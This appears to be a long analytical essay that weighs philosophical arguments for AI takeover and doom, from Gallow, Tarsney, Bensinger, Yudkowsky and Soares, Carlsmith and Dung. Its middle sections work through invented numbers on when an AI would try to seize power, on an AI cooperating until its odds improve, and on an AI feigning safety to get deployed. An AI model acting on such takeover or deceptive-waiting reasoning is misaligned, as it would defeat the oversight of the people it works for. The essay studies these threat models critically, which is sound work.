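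Sia's first choice may also affect which choices she has later. For example, she might be able to either stop now or acquire a laboratory, which she could then use in three different ways. Three of her four plans begin with acquiring the laboratory, so if each plan is equally likely to be best, she will acquire it 75% of the time. Gallow does find a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. But in an online discussion of his draft, he noted that the two biases can conflict, because a path with many later choices is also less predictable. He said he had no idea which would be stronger in the case he had been asked about.

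He also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom predicted, but none towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even desire preservation, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Bales and colleagues also mention that an AI might regard improving itself as a risk, because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor.

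The weakest part of Gallow's model is the assumption that the value an AI assigns to one world is no guide to the values it assigns to others. An AI that wants paperclips will value two worlds almost equally if they contain the same number of paperclips and differ only in the colour of a bus. In Gallow's model the values of those two worlds would be unrelated, and almost no AI that anyone trains will have desires like that. Gallow agrees that objections should target his way of assigning probabilities, and he asks critics to say which probabilities they would use instead. That is a fair request to make of anyone who claims that *most* goals lead to power-seeking.

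### When more power is better

Tarsney defends part of the claim. His *random agent* maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between any outcomes must not change the probabilities, every region of possible utility functions must have a nonzero probability, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. These conditions are meant to express ignorance of what the agent wants.

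He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. One position is more powerful than another if it makes a larger set of lotteries available, but "larger" can mean several things:

| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | More likely to choose it than the other |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities a little in any direction | Almost certain to choose it |
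| A larger set once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| A larger set once we relabel the outcomes, again with room in every direction | More likely to choose it than the other |

Survival fits the first row fairly well. A living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, and it also has other options. Gallow reaches a different result partly because his agent can care about how an outcome comes about, so doing nothing and being dead count as different worlds even if everything else is the same. The doom argument depends on goals about states of the world, and Tarsney's treatment seems more suitable for those.

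But in practice, most choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power would let us predict, for every choice, which option a random agent is more likely to prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other kind lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

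An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It would prefer the power to rule one out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It would prefer the power to promote one, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we can't say which power a random agent would choose without knowing more about the goals it is likely to have.

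This difficulty shrinks when an agent could get nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so it can do whatever a less powerful agent could do, and no utility maximiser would prefer another position. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to help predict what an AI will do if its abilities give it a good chance of such power. It will help much less if AIs have many rivals, so that none can control everything and seeking power is risky.

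Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, and he leaves open whether they would be disinclined to seek power. He also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. When several friends order a pizza, they may all want mushrooms but be willing to defer to anyone who suggests something else. Each of them then has absolute power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

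### Takeover compared with the alternatives

Having absolute power is better than not having it, but an AI can only choose to *try* for it, and the attempt might fail. It could instead trade with people, agree on a compromise, or simply carry on with the work they gave it. An attempt is worth making, by the AI's own standards, if

p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(best alternative)

where p is the chance of success and U is the AI's utility.

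The numbers below are invented. Success is worth 1, before counting any harm to people. Failure is worth 0 because people shut the AI down. The insatiable AI's utility is proportional to its share of all the resources it could ever reach. The modest AI wants something that takes few resources, such as proofs of a few thousand theorems.

| Option | Insatiable AI | Modest AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint: it does the work people give it | 0.001 | 0.80 |
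| Trade: it works for pay and buys what it needs | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Compromise: people let it have a tenth of everything | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Takeover attempt with a 30% chance of success | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Takeover attempt with a 97% chance of success | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The insatiable AI would attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail, because it would gain far more by winning than from any deal people are likely to offer. The modest AI would accept a compromise unless it was almost sure to win.

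Now suppose each AI has some concern for people and would lose 0.05 if its takeover harmed humanity, so that success is worth 0.95. With a 97% chance of success, an attempt is worth about 0.92. That is low enough for the modest AI to accept the compromise, but the insatiable AI would still attempt a takeover. It would prefer a tenth of everything only if it counted the harm as a loss of about 0.90 or more. The insatiable AI is dangerous because it cares so much about something else, while a modest AI is dangerous only if it cares almost nothing about people. These are the two kinds of extreme misalignment that Thorstad describes.

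A compromise is also worth less if the AI doesn't trust people to keep it. If the modest AI thought there was a 20% chance that they would break the agreement and shut it down, the compromise would be worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the AI would rather trade, which is worth 0.90. Leaving aside any concern for people, it would attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success was above 90%, instead of 95%. People could make themselves safer by keeping their promises to AIs, at least to modest ones.

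An AI with the wrong goals may behave well now because it is waiting for a better chance to seize power. Suppose the insatiable AI has a 30% chance of success if it attacks today and would have a 97% chance in five years, but there is only a 50% chance that people will leave it running with the same goals until then. Waiting gives it a 0.5 × 0.97, or about 49%, chance of success, so it does better to cooperate for five years and then attack. Until then, developers would see an AI that did its work and caused no trouble.

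Whether an AI would seek power depends as much on its chance of success as on its goal, and that chance may depend on people's choices. Bales and colleagues suggest that AIs could gain power through exceptional abilities or sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy. People might also hand power over, for instance by letting AI control military drones, which would leave less for an AI to seize. Rival AIs and careful monitoring, however, would lower the chance of success.

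The doom argument could state what it needs from all this as follows:

*The powerful AI will have a real chance of taking control, and by its own goals that chance will be worth more than anything it could get while people remain in charge.*

This premise is about one AI and the options it has, so it doesn't depend on how many possible goals favour power. It does require that the AI either has a goal that is hard to satisfy in a world run by humans, or is very likely to succeed in taking power and cares very little about people. Companies might well train an AI to pursue an insatiable goal, such as "make as much money as possible".

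### Is power-seeking inevitable?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay called *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. It warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei is worried about AI, but he objects to the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power over people. He thinks the argument relies on general claims about incentives, which can't show what a trained system will be like.

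The objection applies to the step from goal realisation to goal pursuit. An AI might have an incentive to seek power, and even know that it does, without that incentive becoming its strongest motive. Many capable people could gain from lying to their friends but hardly ever consider it.

One possible reply is that an AI with no tendency to seek power would be too weak to matter. To run a large company, for example, an AI would have to obtain money, information and the authority to make decisions, and to keep working when something got in its way. This is a good reason to think that useful AIs will probably seek some power, but not that they will keep seeking it when people tell them to stop. A good manager asks for a bigger budget but accepts the board's refusal, and developers can try to train AIs to stop in the same way.

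Tarsney says that if we know nothing about an AI's preferences, it is no more likely to have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power than an intrinsic attraction to it. Developers know more than that, because they can reward an AI for asking permission and penalise it for exceeding its authority. This training might fail, or teach the AI to avoid only the kinds of power-seeking that its supervisors notice.

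Amodei's criticism therefore counts against the claim that power-seeking is nearly certain. Someone who thinks it is only likely can accept the criticism, but then has to say which goals a trained AI will probably have and how strongly it will hold them. Instrumental convergence was attractive largely because it seemed to make those predictions unnecessary.

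## A version that rests on defaults

Rob Bensinger's argument of May 2023 requires much less information about an AI's goals. It needs only an AI that steers towards outcomes and doesn't value human survival as an end. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is about "STEM-level AGI", meaning a system that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

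1. Without a breakthrough in alignment, a STEM-level AGI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival as an end will, as a strong default, want to kill all humans if it can.
2. Without such a breakthrough, STEM-level AGIs will, as a strong default, not value human survival as an end.
3. Without a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, developers will, as a strong default, make early STEM-level AGIs capable enough to understand their situation and kill all humans.
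4. If it is very likely that neither breakthrough will come before STEM-level AGI, then, given 1, 2 and 3, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
5. It is very likely that neither breakthrough will come in time.
6. Therefore early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.

Bensinger uses "early" to mean within five years of a developer recognising that it could build such a system within a year.

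He also tries to explain why careful developers wouldn't save us. Other groups soon matched GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so he expects many developers will be able to build dangerous systems soon after the first one can, and some will be reckless. A careful developer could try to use its own AGI to stop everyone else's, which he calls a pivotal act, but he thinks an AGI capable of that would be very hard to make safe. This is an improvement on Erhardt's sixteen lines, which contain nothing about how powerful the AI will be or whether anyone will stop it.

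### What the argument no longer needs

Erhardt had to show that most possible utility functions are hostile, which requires a way of measuring an infinite set. Bensinger's second premise is about the systems people will build, so he doesn't need such a measure. His argument also doesn't require the AI to feel hostility, just as a company can drain a marsh to build houses without disliking the frogs that live there.

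The AI also doesn't need a utility function. Bensinger contrasts a system that steers towards outcomes with the sphex, a wasp that follows fixed routines whatever their results. A system can steer in his sense even if it has several conflicting goals, its goals change over time, or it has no model of itself. The steering might come from several systems working together, with people passing messages between them.

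One reader objected that a machine could not steer towards a state of the world because it could not hold a complete description of one. Bensinger replied that the machine only needs a test that some possible worlds pass and others fail. For example, it could aim for an odd number of promethium atoms in a certain region of space without knowing anything else about the universe.

This weak sense of "goal" makes it easier to believe that an AI will have goals, but harder to believe that those goals will make it want to kill people. Another reader pointed out that an AI can competently act on its preferences without having a coherent goal that it would want other powerful systems to share. The reader said such an AI could still be frightening, but we couldn't tell in advance that it would push very hard in any direction. For instance, an AI whose goals keep changing may never stick with a plan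 long enough to take over the world.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* tries to avoid this difficulty by attributing the danger to plans instead of agents. Bensinger imagines choosing a plan at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious feat, such as running a human brain on a computer at high speed, with weights that depend on each plan's length in some formal language. He thinks carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone, because most plans that succeed at something so difficult involve gathering resources and removing threats.

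But this has the same problem of measuring an infinite set, this time of plans rather than utility functions. Bensinger also has to assume that current methods will produce something more like a random successful plan than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. A critic who thinks training makes AIs more like people will reject that assumption.

An AI that is indifferent to people also wouldn't necessarily kill them. A commenter on the 2023 argument pointed out that an AI which depends on human industry would have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace everything they do for it. That might take much longer than learning to do science. This dependence would give people more time, but it wouldn't make them safe in the end unless they used that time well.

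An AI indifferent to human survival might never be dangerous, for example if it refuses to act without permission. Bensinger allows for such exceptions, and thinks a safe AGI would more likely be one that doesn't represent humans in its thinking at all. Premise 1 therefore depends on his claim that developers won't know how to make these exceptions reliable in a very capable system.

### Three defaults together

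The argument is valid by modus ponens, but premise 4 just states that the other premises imply the conclusion. There is good reason to doubt it, because each of Bensinger's three defaults could be true as a default even if at least one of them failed in most cases.

If "strong default" means a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three defaults hold could be as low as 40%. Out of ten equally likely futures, each default could fail in a different two, leaving only four in which all three hold. If the defaults are independent, the probability is about 51%. These figures assume that no breakthrough comes. If there is a 10% chance that one does, the argument guarantees a probability of ruin of only about 36% in the first case and 46% in the second, neither of which is "very likely".

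Bensinger anticipated this objection. He says he could answer it by switching to a probabilistic argument, or by defining "strong default" as "strong enough to make premise 4 true". He also considers premise 4 "fairly obvious at a glance".

The stipulation works, but it makes the first three premises much harder to defend. Suppose "very likely" means at least 90%, and the chance that no breakthrough comes is 95%. The probability that all three defaults hold must then be nearly 95%. If they are independent and equally strong, each needs a probability of about 98%. Showing that developers will fail 98% of the time to make an AI value human survival is harder than showing that they will probably fail.

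The defaults might not be independent, though, and that could help Bensinger's argument. He considers a world with many AGIs, one of which can kill everyone. If none of the others values human survival, he argues, they will have no reason to stop it, and may even help it in order to remove a threat. If he is right, premise 2 makes the capability in premise 3 more dangerous, because no other AI will defend us. But the same dependence could also weaken his argument, since a method that made some powerful AIs care about people could give people allies against the rest.

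The word "default" is ambiguous too. The default language on a phone is the one it uses if nobody changes the settings, but we can't infer much from that about how many people will change them. Developers do try to change what their AIs want, by testing and retraining them, and most of that work is too ordinary to count as a breakthrough. Bensinger's defaults must therefore hold despite all this ordinary work.

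Premise 5, by contrast, is stronger than the argument needs. Bensinger acknowledges that even if a breakthrough came, it might not prevent ruin. He keeps the strong version because he "weakly" predicts no breakthroughs, but a weak prediction hardly justifies calling something very likely.

He could instead say that no *sufficient* breakthrough will come, and change premises 1 to 3 to match. But if a sufficient breakthrough is one that prevents ruin, a reader can't judge premise 5 without first deciding how probable ruin is. To avoid that, he would have to describe the breakthrough without reference to ruin, for example as a reliable way of checking what an AI wants.

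### Yudkowsky's version of 2016

Bensinger recommended an older text as a starting point for anyone who wanted a roughly deductive argument. The economist Bryan Caplan had asked people who worry about one particular disaster why it troubles them more than all the others. Yudkowsky (2016), in *So Far*, answered with four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied:

1. Intelligence can serve any compact goal, and AIs are not automatically nice.
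2. An AI doesn't have to hate people to hurt them, because a wide range of goals would give it reason to gain resources and hide its intentions.
3. It is plausible that AIs could gain ability very quickly, or become far more capable than humans, or both.
4. Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem to solve.

The fourth statement serves the same purpose as Bensinger's fourth premise, but the conclusion is much weaker, since a critical problem can still be easy to solve. Yudkowsky therefore added reasons to think the problem is hard. Superhuman intelligence would strain methods that work on weaker systems, just as rockets explode under stresses that a bridge never has to bear. A superhuman AI could also prevent people from repairing it, leaving it as out of reach as a probe on its way to Neptune whose antenna has failed. If the AI turned against a safety measure, that measure would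 have to withstand an intelligent opponent, as a cryptographic code does. Finally, developers' immediate incentives don't lead them to work on any of this. He concluded that if nothing changed, self-replicating probes would spread from Earth and turn every galaxy they could reach into something of no significant value.

Caplan (2016), in a reply also called *So Far*, accepted the second statement and agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He rejected the third "at least in spirit" and denied that the fourth followed. He said that humans aren't automatically nice either, so this was a "flimsy reason to worry". To reach the conclusion, Yudkowsky would need a premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because governments would make such AIs on purpose, and he didn't think they would be any scarier than un-nice governments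 already are.

In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that "possibility" means nothing and only probabilities matter. He asked whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't be dangerous even if it were smarter than us, that no such machine would become much smarter than us, or that nobody would build one by accident. Another commenter noted that the second statement, which Caplan had accepted, seems to imply that dangerous AIs would be easy to build by accident.

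Caplan is right that orthogonality alone doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely. Accepting the second statement doesn't commit him to expecting accidents, because it describes what a paperclip maximiser would do, not how often developers will make something like one. Bensinger's second premise fills the gap Caplan found, and is much stronger than the premise Caplan offered.

### The book of 2025

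Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone will die. Mowshowitz agrees in his *Book Review*, except that he would add "probably".

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) lays out the book's reasoning in order, so readers can compare the three versions.

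| | Yudkowsky, 2016 | Bensinger, 2023 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the AI have goals? | Its intelligence can serve any compact goal | By strong default, it will steer towards outcomes | Training it to succeed is training it to want |
| Will it care about people? | Not automatically | By strong default, no | No, its goals will be strange and alien |
| Could it defeat us? | A very large advantage is plausible | By strong default, early systems could | Yes, with ease |
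| Why won't people prevent it? | The problem is hard and incentives are weak | No breakthrough is likely in time | The problem is beyond present knowledge and skill |
| Conclusion | Ruin if nothing changes | Ruin is very likely | If anyone builds it this way, everyone dies |

The book's conclusion is conditional, so to get a probability of ruin we also need to know how likely people are to build superintelligence in this way. If the conditional were certain and there were a 50% chance that people would build it this way, the chance of ruin by this route would be 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares separately predict that somebody will build superintelligence, because companies are trying to, AI can speed up the research, and no law of physics forbids it. Bensinger's premise about breakthroughs has become part of the condition, since after a breakthrough people would no longer be relying on present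 understanding.

This version mainly adds the claim that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them. A programmer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at the billions of numbers in a neural network and see how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not what its DNA will lead it to do.

Analogies support several of the other steps. The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training will produce strange goals. Another analogy compares a fight with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The 2016 comparisons with space probes and intelligent opponents appear again, along with nuclear reactors, an example of a process that can run away faster than people can respond. Adler, in a review also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the space comparison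 with the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its makers hadn't perfectly anticipated the conditions it would meet.

Kraus objects that it is risky to reason by analogy about a technology without a clear precedent. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to those who find AI less worrying than nuclear weapons by noting that the weapons don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus points out that this is another analogy, and that someone could counter it with one of their own, since nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives and today's AI from fairly harmless chat assistants. The probe analogy does illustrate a real problem, which is that engineers can't learn from a mistake that prevents them from trying again. But some probes arrive safely, and the analogy doesn't show how likely such a mistake is.

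### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

The 2016 version included rapid gains in ability as a numbered statement. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that the book gives the idea two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. She thinks the argument depends on it, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, she argues, people will have many attempts and will learn something from each system that applies to the next. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump, and she disagreed.

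Bensinger defends him with an example in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose someone says that a general can never stage a coup because he gets only one new soldier a day. His army will still be large enough eventually. Testing him before then shows little about what he will do once a coup could succeed. If we train him while he is weak to stop thinking about coups, that training has to keep working after he becomes strong.

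The example shows that abilities can grow smoothly while the incentive to rebel changes sharply. This is a good part of the answer to Kraus's question of why we should expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs powerful enough to kill everyone.

But slow growth could still help, because an AI may try to take over too early. Suppose ten independent AIs each have a 10% chance of trying at a stage when an attempt would fail four times out of five. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so people would probably see a failed attempt before a successful one. If all ten were copies of the same system and made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10%. A sudden jump might leave no time for these early attempts. The argument doesn't require a jump, but without one it is weaker and needs the further premise that people will either get no warning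 or fail to act on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do address this by saying that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus answers that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own. He also finds the people in their takeover story implausibly passive. The developers of the fictional AI, Sable, do no real safety testing even though it can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague. A story like this can show that a takeover is possible, but people could have stopped Sable at each point where it got lucky.

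### Growing and wanting

Collier has another objection to the claim that developers grow AIs. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected programmers to craft AI by hand, and he already thought it would end up with alien values because its values would change drastically as it improved itself. Collier asks why the method matters if he would draw the same conclusion either way. A defender of the book could reply that each method is dangerous for its own reason. But that reply needs a separate reason to think growing AIs is dangerous, and Collier thinks growing them from human writing may give them values closer to ours.

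According to Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer later added some contrary evidence from an Anthropic report. When researchers told AI models that a negative judgement of a transcript would get its author "punished", the models judged it positively about 74% of the time. When told that a *positive* judgement would lead to punishment, they did so only 3% of the time. The models were apparently choosing their answers partly for their effects, which is steering in Bensinger's sense. But they were steering towards sparing somebody, and over a single task, so the result supports the claim that AIs will have goals much better than the claim that those goals will be alien.

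Transformer's *Book Review* says the book has no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around when getting rid of them might serve our aims better. Part of the explanation is surely that many people care about monkeys. In that case the example counts against Bensinger's second premise, because evolution gave us some concern for monkeys without ever selecting for it. It doesn't count against the first premise, which is only about agents that *don't* value the survival of the weaker species.

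The philosopher William MacAskill suggested that a misaligned AI might be safe if it disliked risk. Bensinger replies that leaving humans in charge can be the riskier choice for an AI, since humans might build a less cautious rival. This is true in some situations, but not by default in all of them, so an AI that is indifferent to people but doesn't attack them remains possible.

### Getting help from AI

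Kraus thinks the most important reason for optimism is that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem would be too intelligent to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Bensinger, paraphrasing a colleague, expects one of four results: the AI is stumped too, it works against the researchers, it is confidently wrong, or it visibly makes no progress.

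The list leaves out the case optimists have in mind, in which an AI makes useful progress on smaller problems whose solutions people can check, and the results make the next AI somewhat safer. Kraus says only that it is hard to rule out AIs capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone, not that this approach will work. His claim is enough to counter an argument that ruin is nearly certain, though it wouldn't refute someone who thought ruin was merely likely.

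### How sure is the book entitled to be?

*A reply to MacAskill* also rejects a common version of the book's thesis, that research on present AIs is irrelevant to superintelligence, and says the book claims only that such research is insufficient. This is easier to believe, but MacAskill responded by asking how anyone could be so confident of it, when researchers might get help from advanced AI and gain extra time by controlling or bargaining with it. He described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and said he still couldn't see the case for a higher figure.

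Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a similar complaint to Bensinger. He said the decisions that matter depend on much weaker claims, with which he and MacAskill largely agree, but that the book emphasizes the claim that ruin is overwhelmingly likely and fails to justify it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* traces this choice to a disagreement about persuasion. MIRI thinks the public may be ready for an unambiguous case, while others in the field think moderation keeps them on speaking terms with governments and companies.

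Bensinger replied that agreement on slowing AI down and monitoring computing power matters far more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or something worse. That is a sensible view of policy, but Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. A chain of premises can guarantee a probability that high only if the premises' individual chances of being false add up to no more than 0.5%.

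## Versions that multiply probabilities

Someone who doubts that ruin is nearly certain can still estimate its probability by splitting the argument into steps, assigning each step a probability given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying these probabilities.

A blogger's short argument for doom, published in 2025, has four steps. People will build superintelligent AI, it will pursue long-term goals, people won't manage to give it the goals they want, and it will then kill everyone or do something about as bad. If each step is given a 50% chance, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The blogger's own figures were 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which also multiply to about 6%. The first figure was the chance of superintelligence within ten years. Someone considering the whole century might raise it to 90% and, keeping the other three figures, would get about 11%.

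### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made a more careful calculation of this kind. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith tried not to rely on utility functions. He set the deadline at 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

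| By 2070, in paraphrase | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
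| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

By an existential catastrophe he means, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People could survive one.

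Premises 3 and 5 lower the overall probability most. To be safe enough in Carlsmith's sense, an AI has to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, and developers could help ensure this by limiting its abilities or watching it closely. He also doubts that dangerous systems would often look attractive to deploy. An AI might pretend to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed, and it would have to avoid being caught. On premise 5, a trillion-dollar disaster, about six times as costly as Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control.

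Almost no inference in Carlsmith's argument is open to dispute. If premises 5 and 6 are true, a catastrophe happens, and premises 1 to 4 mainly help readers judge how likely premise 5 is. A critic therefore has to dispute Carlsmith's probabilities, whereas the worst faults in Erhardt's argument were in the inferences from one line to the next.

Carlsmith doesn't put much trust in these numbers. His best estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Moderate differences in the premises change the result a lot, since six premises at 60% each give less than 5%, while six at 80% give 26%. The product is also a lower bound, and he would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate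 to more than 10%.

Carlsmith kept the argument in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, a 2025 chapter for an Oxford University Press collection. Thorstad takes the chapter's six premises but leaves out their conditions, so each becomes a claim about what will happen. This does no harm when he criticises them one at a time, but Carlsmith's probabilities no longer fit the premises. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is the chance of disempowerment if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Without assuming that damage, his estimate as of 2021 for disempowerment by this route was only about 5%, because it includes the uncertainty about the earlier premises. Multiplying that 5% by the other probabilities would count that uncertainty twice.

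### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method produces numbers that are far too small. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%. An argument with *n* steps then gives a probability of about 1/2ⁿ, whatever its subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the format, a problem he calls the multi-stage fallacy.

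Soares's own figures show the effect. Carlsmith's appendix contains a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, again about 5% in all. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in all. When Soares then tried the six-premise version, he got 69%, though his view of AI hadn't changed, and he suspected that even 77% was too low. Carlsmith's two totals are much closer, but he had deliberately made his figures consistent, so the agreement doesn't show that he escaped the bias.

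Soares explains that the steps may share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is so hard to control that each of six steps towards ruin is 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it is easy enough to control that each step is only 10% likely. Each step then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the probability that all six steps happen is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%.

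The mistake in this example is to use 50% every time. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the probability of the second step rises from 50% to 82%. If we update at every step, multiplying gives the right answer. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional for this reason, and he says that accepting premises 2 and 3 makes premise 4 much more likely. But he admits that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so may update too little.

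He also replies that some predictions really do need many things to go a certain way, and their probabilities should be multiplied. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning on New Year's Day is an example. If several steps do share a cause, he would make that cause a premise. For instance, someone forecasting whether Donald Trump would win a nomination should ask directly whether he was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith finds fewer shared causes for AI. How hard alignment is seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives or how well society responds. His best candidate is Yudkowsky's reliability, since if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about some of the premises, we should trust him more about the others.

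Soares's objection is more convincing when he applies it to particular premises. He thinks few AIs would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If so, premise 5 should be much more likely once premise 4 is true. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and said he had been considering revising his figure for premise 5. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his overall probability to about 10%.

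But the argument about format can't justify Soares's 77%. If a bias pulled Carlsmith's answer down, the right answer is higher than 5%, but we don't learn how much higher. Most of the difference between their estimates comes from what the two men believe about AI. Carlsmith says he gives more weight to optimistic possibilities on many separate questions, including how hard alignment is and how quickly AI will improve.

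### Dung's argument to 2100

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung published an argument that looks more like a traditional proof. In paraphrase:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, somebody will build it by then.
3. If somebody builds such AI by 2100, somebody will build a misaligned AI of this kind by then.
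4. If somebody builds a misaligned AI of this kind by 2100, somebody will build one that also tries to disempower humanity.
5. If somebody builds one that tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.
6. Therefore humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

The argument is valid. Premises 1 and 2 imply that somebody will build powerful AI, and three more uses of modus ponens lead to the conclusion.

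Premise 5 is close to true by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. He compares this to saying that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him. The small exception is timing, since an AI built in December 2099 might not finish until 2101. If other AIs or a well-prepared government could defeat an AI, it isn't capable in Dung's sense, so anyone who expects successful resistance should doubt one of the first three premises.

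Dung supports premise 1 by pointing out that AIs process information very quickly, don't get tired and are easy to copy. He thinks an AI could disempower us without being superintelligent if it was better than humans in enough of the areas that bring power. He also relies on a forecast that the computing power available for training the largest AIs will grow roughly ten-billionfold between 2025 and 2100. He grants that a nuclear war might halt progress, and tells readers to lower their confidence accordingly.

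The arguments for premises 2 to 4 are familiar. AI would be useful, and countries would find it hard to agree not to build it (premise 2). Alignment is difficult, and with many developers somebody would probably fail (premise 3). Disempowering humanity would help with a wide range of goals (premise 4). Thorstad attacks this last inference, since power can be useful to an agent that doesn't try to take it.

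Dung concludes that humanity *will* lose control, but he doesn't expect readers to be certain of it. He asks them to estimate how likely the premises are and to treat the probability that all are true as a minimum for the conclusion's probability. If a reader gives the premises 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 100%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the minimum is about 30%. His argument therefore works much like Carlsmith's, although it looks more like a proof.

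Readers can easily assign the wrong probabilities to premises 2 to 5, because they all begin with "if". Logicians usually count an "if ... then" sentence as true whenever its first part is false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will be capable of building the AI, and a 50% chance that somebody will build it if humanity is capable. The premise "if humanity is capable, somebody will build it" is false only when humanity is capable but nobody builds it. That has a probability of 25%, so the premise is 75% likely to be true. Multiplying 50% by 75% gives 37.5%, but the chance that somebody builds the AI is only 25%. To get the right product, readers have to suppose that the first part of each premise is true and then estimate how likely the second part is.

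### Ways to survive

A short argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, has only two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

This is modus ponens again, so humanity can survive only if a premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways for that to happen, and a difficulty for each:

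| Survival story | Which premise fails? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | 1 | AI is improving quickly, with a lot of money and talent behind it |
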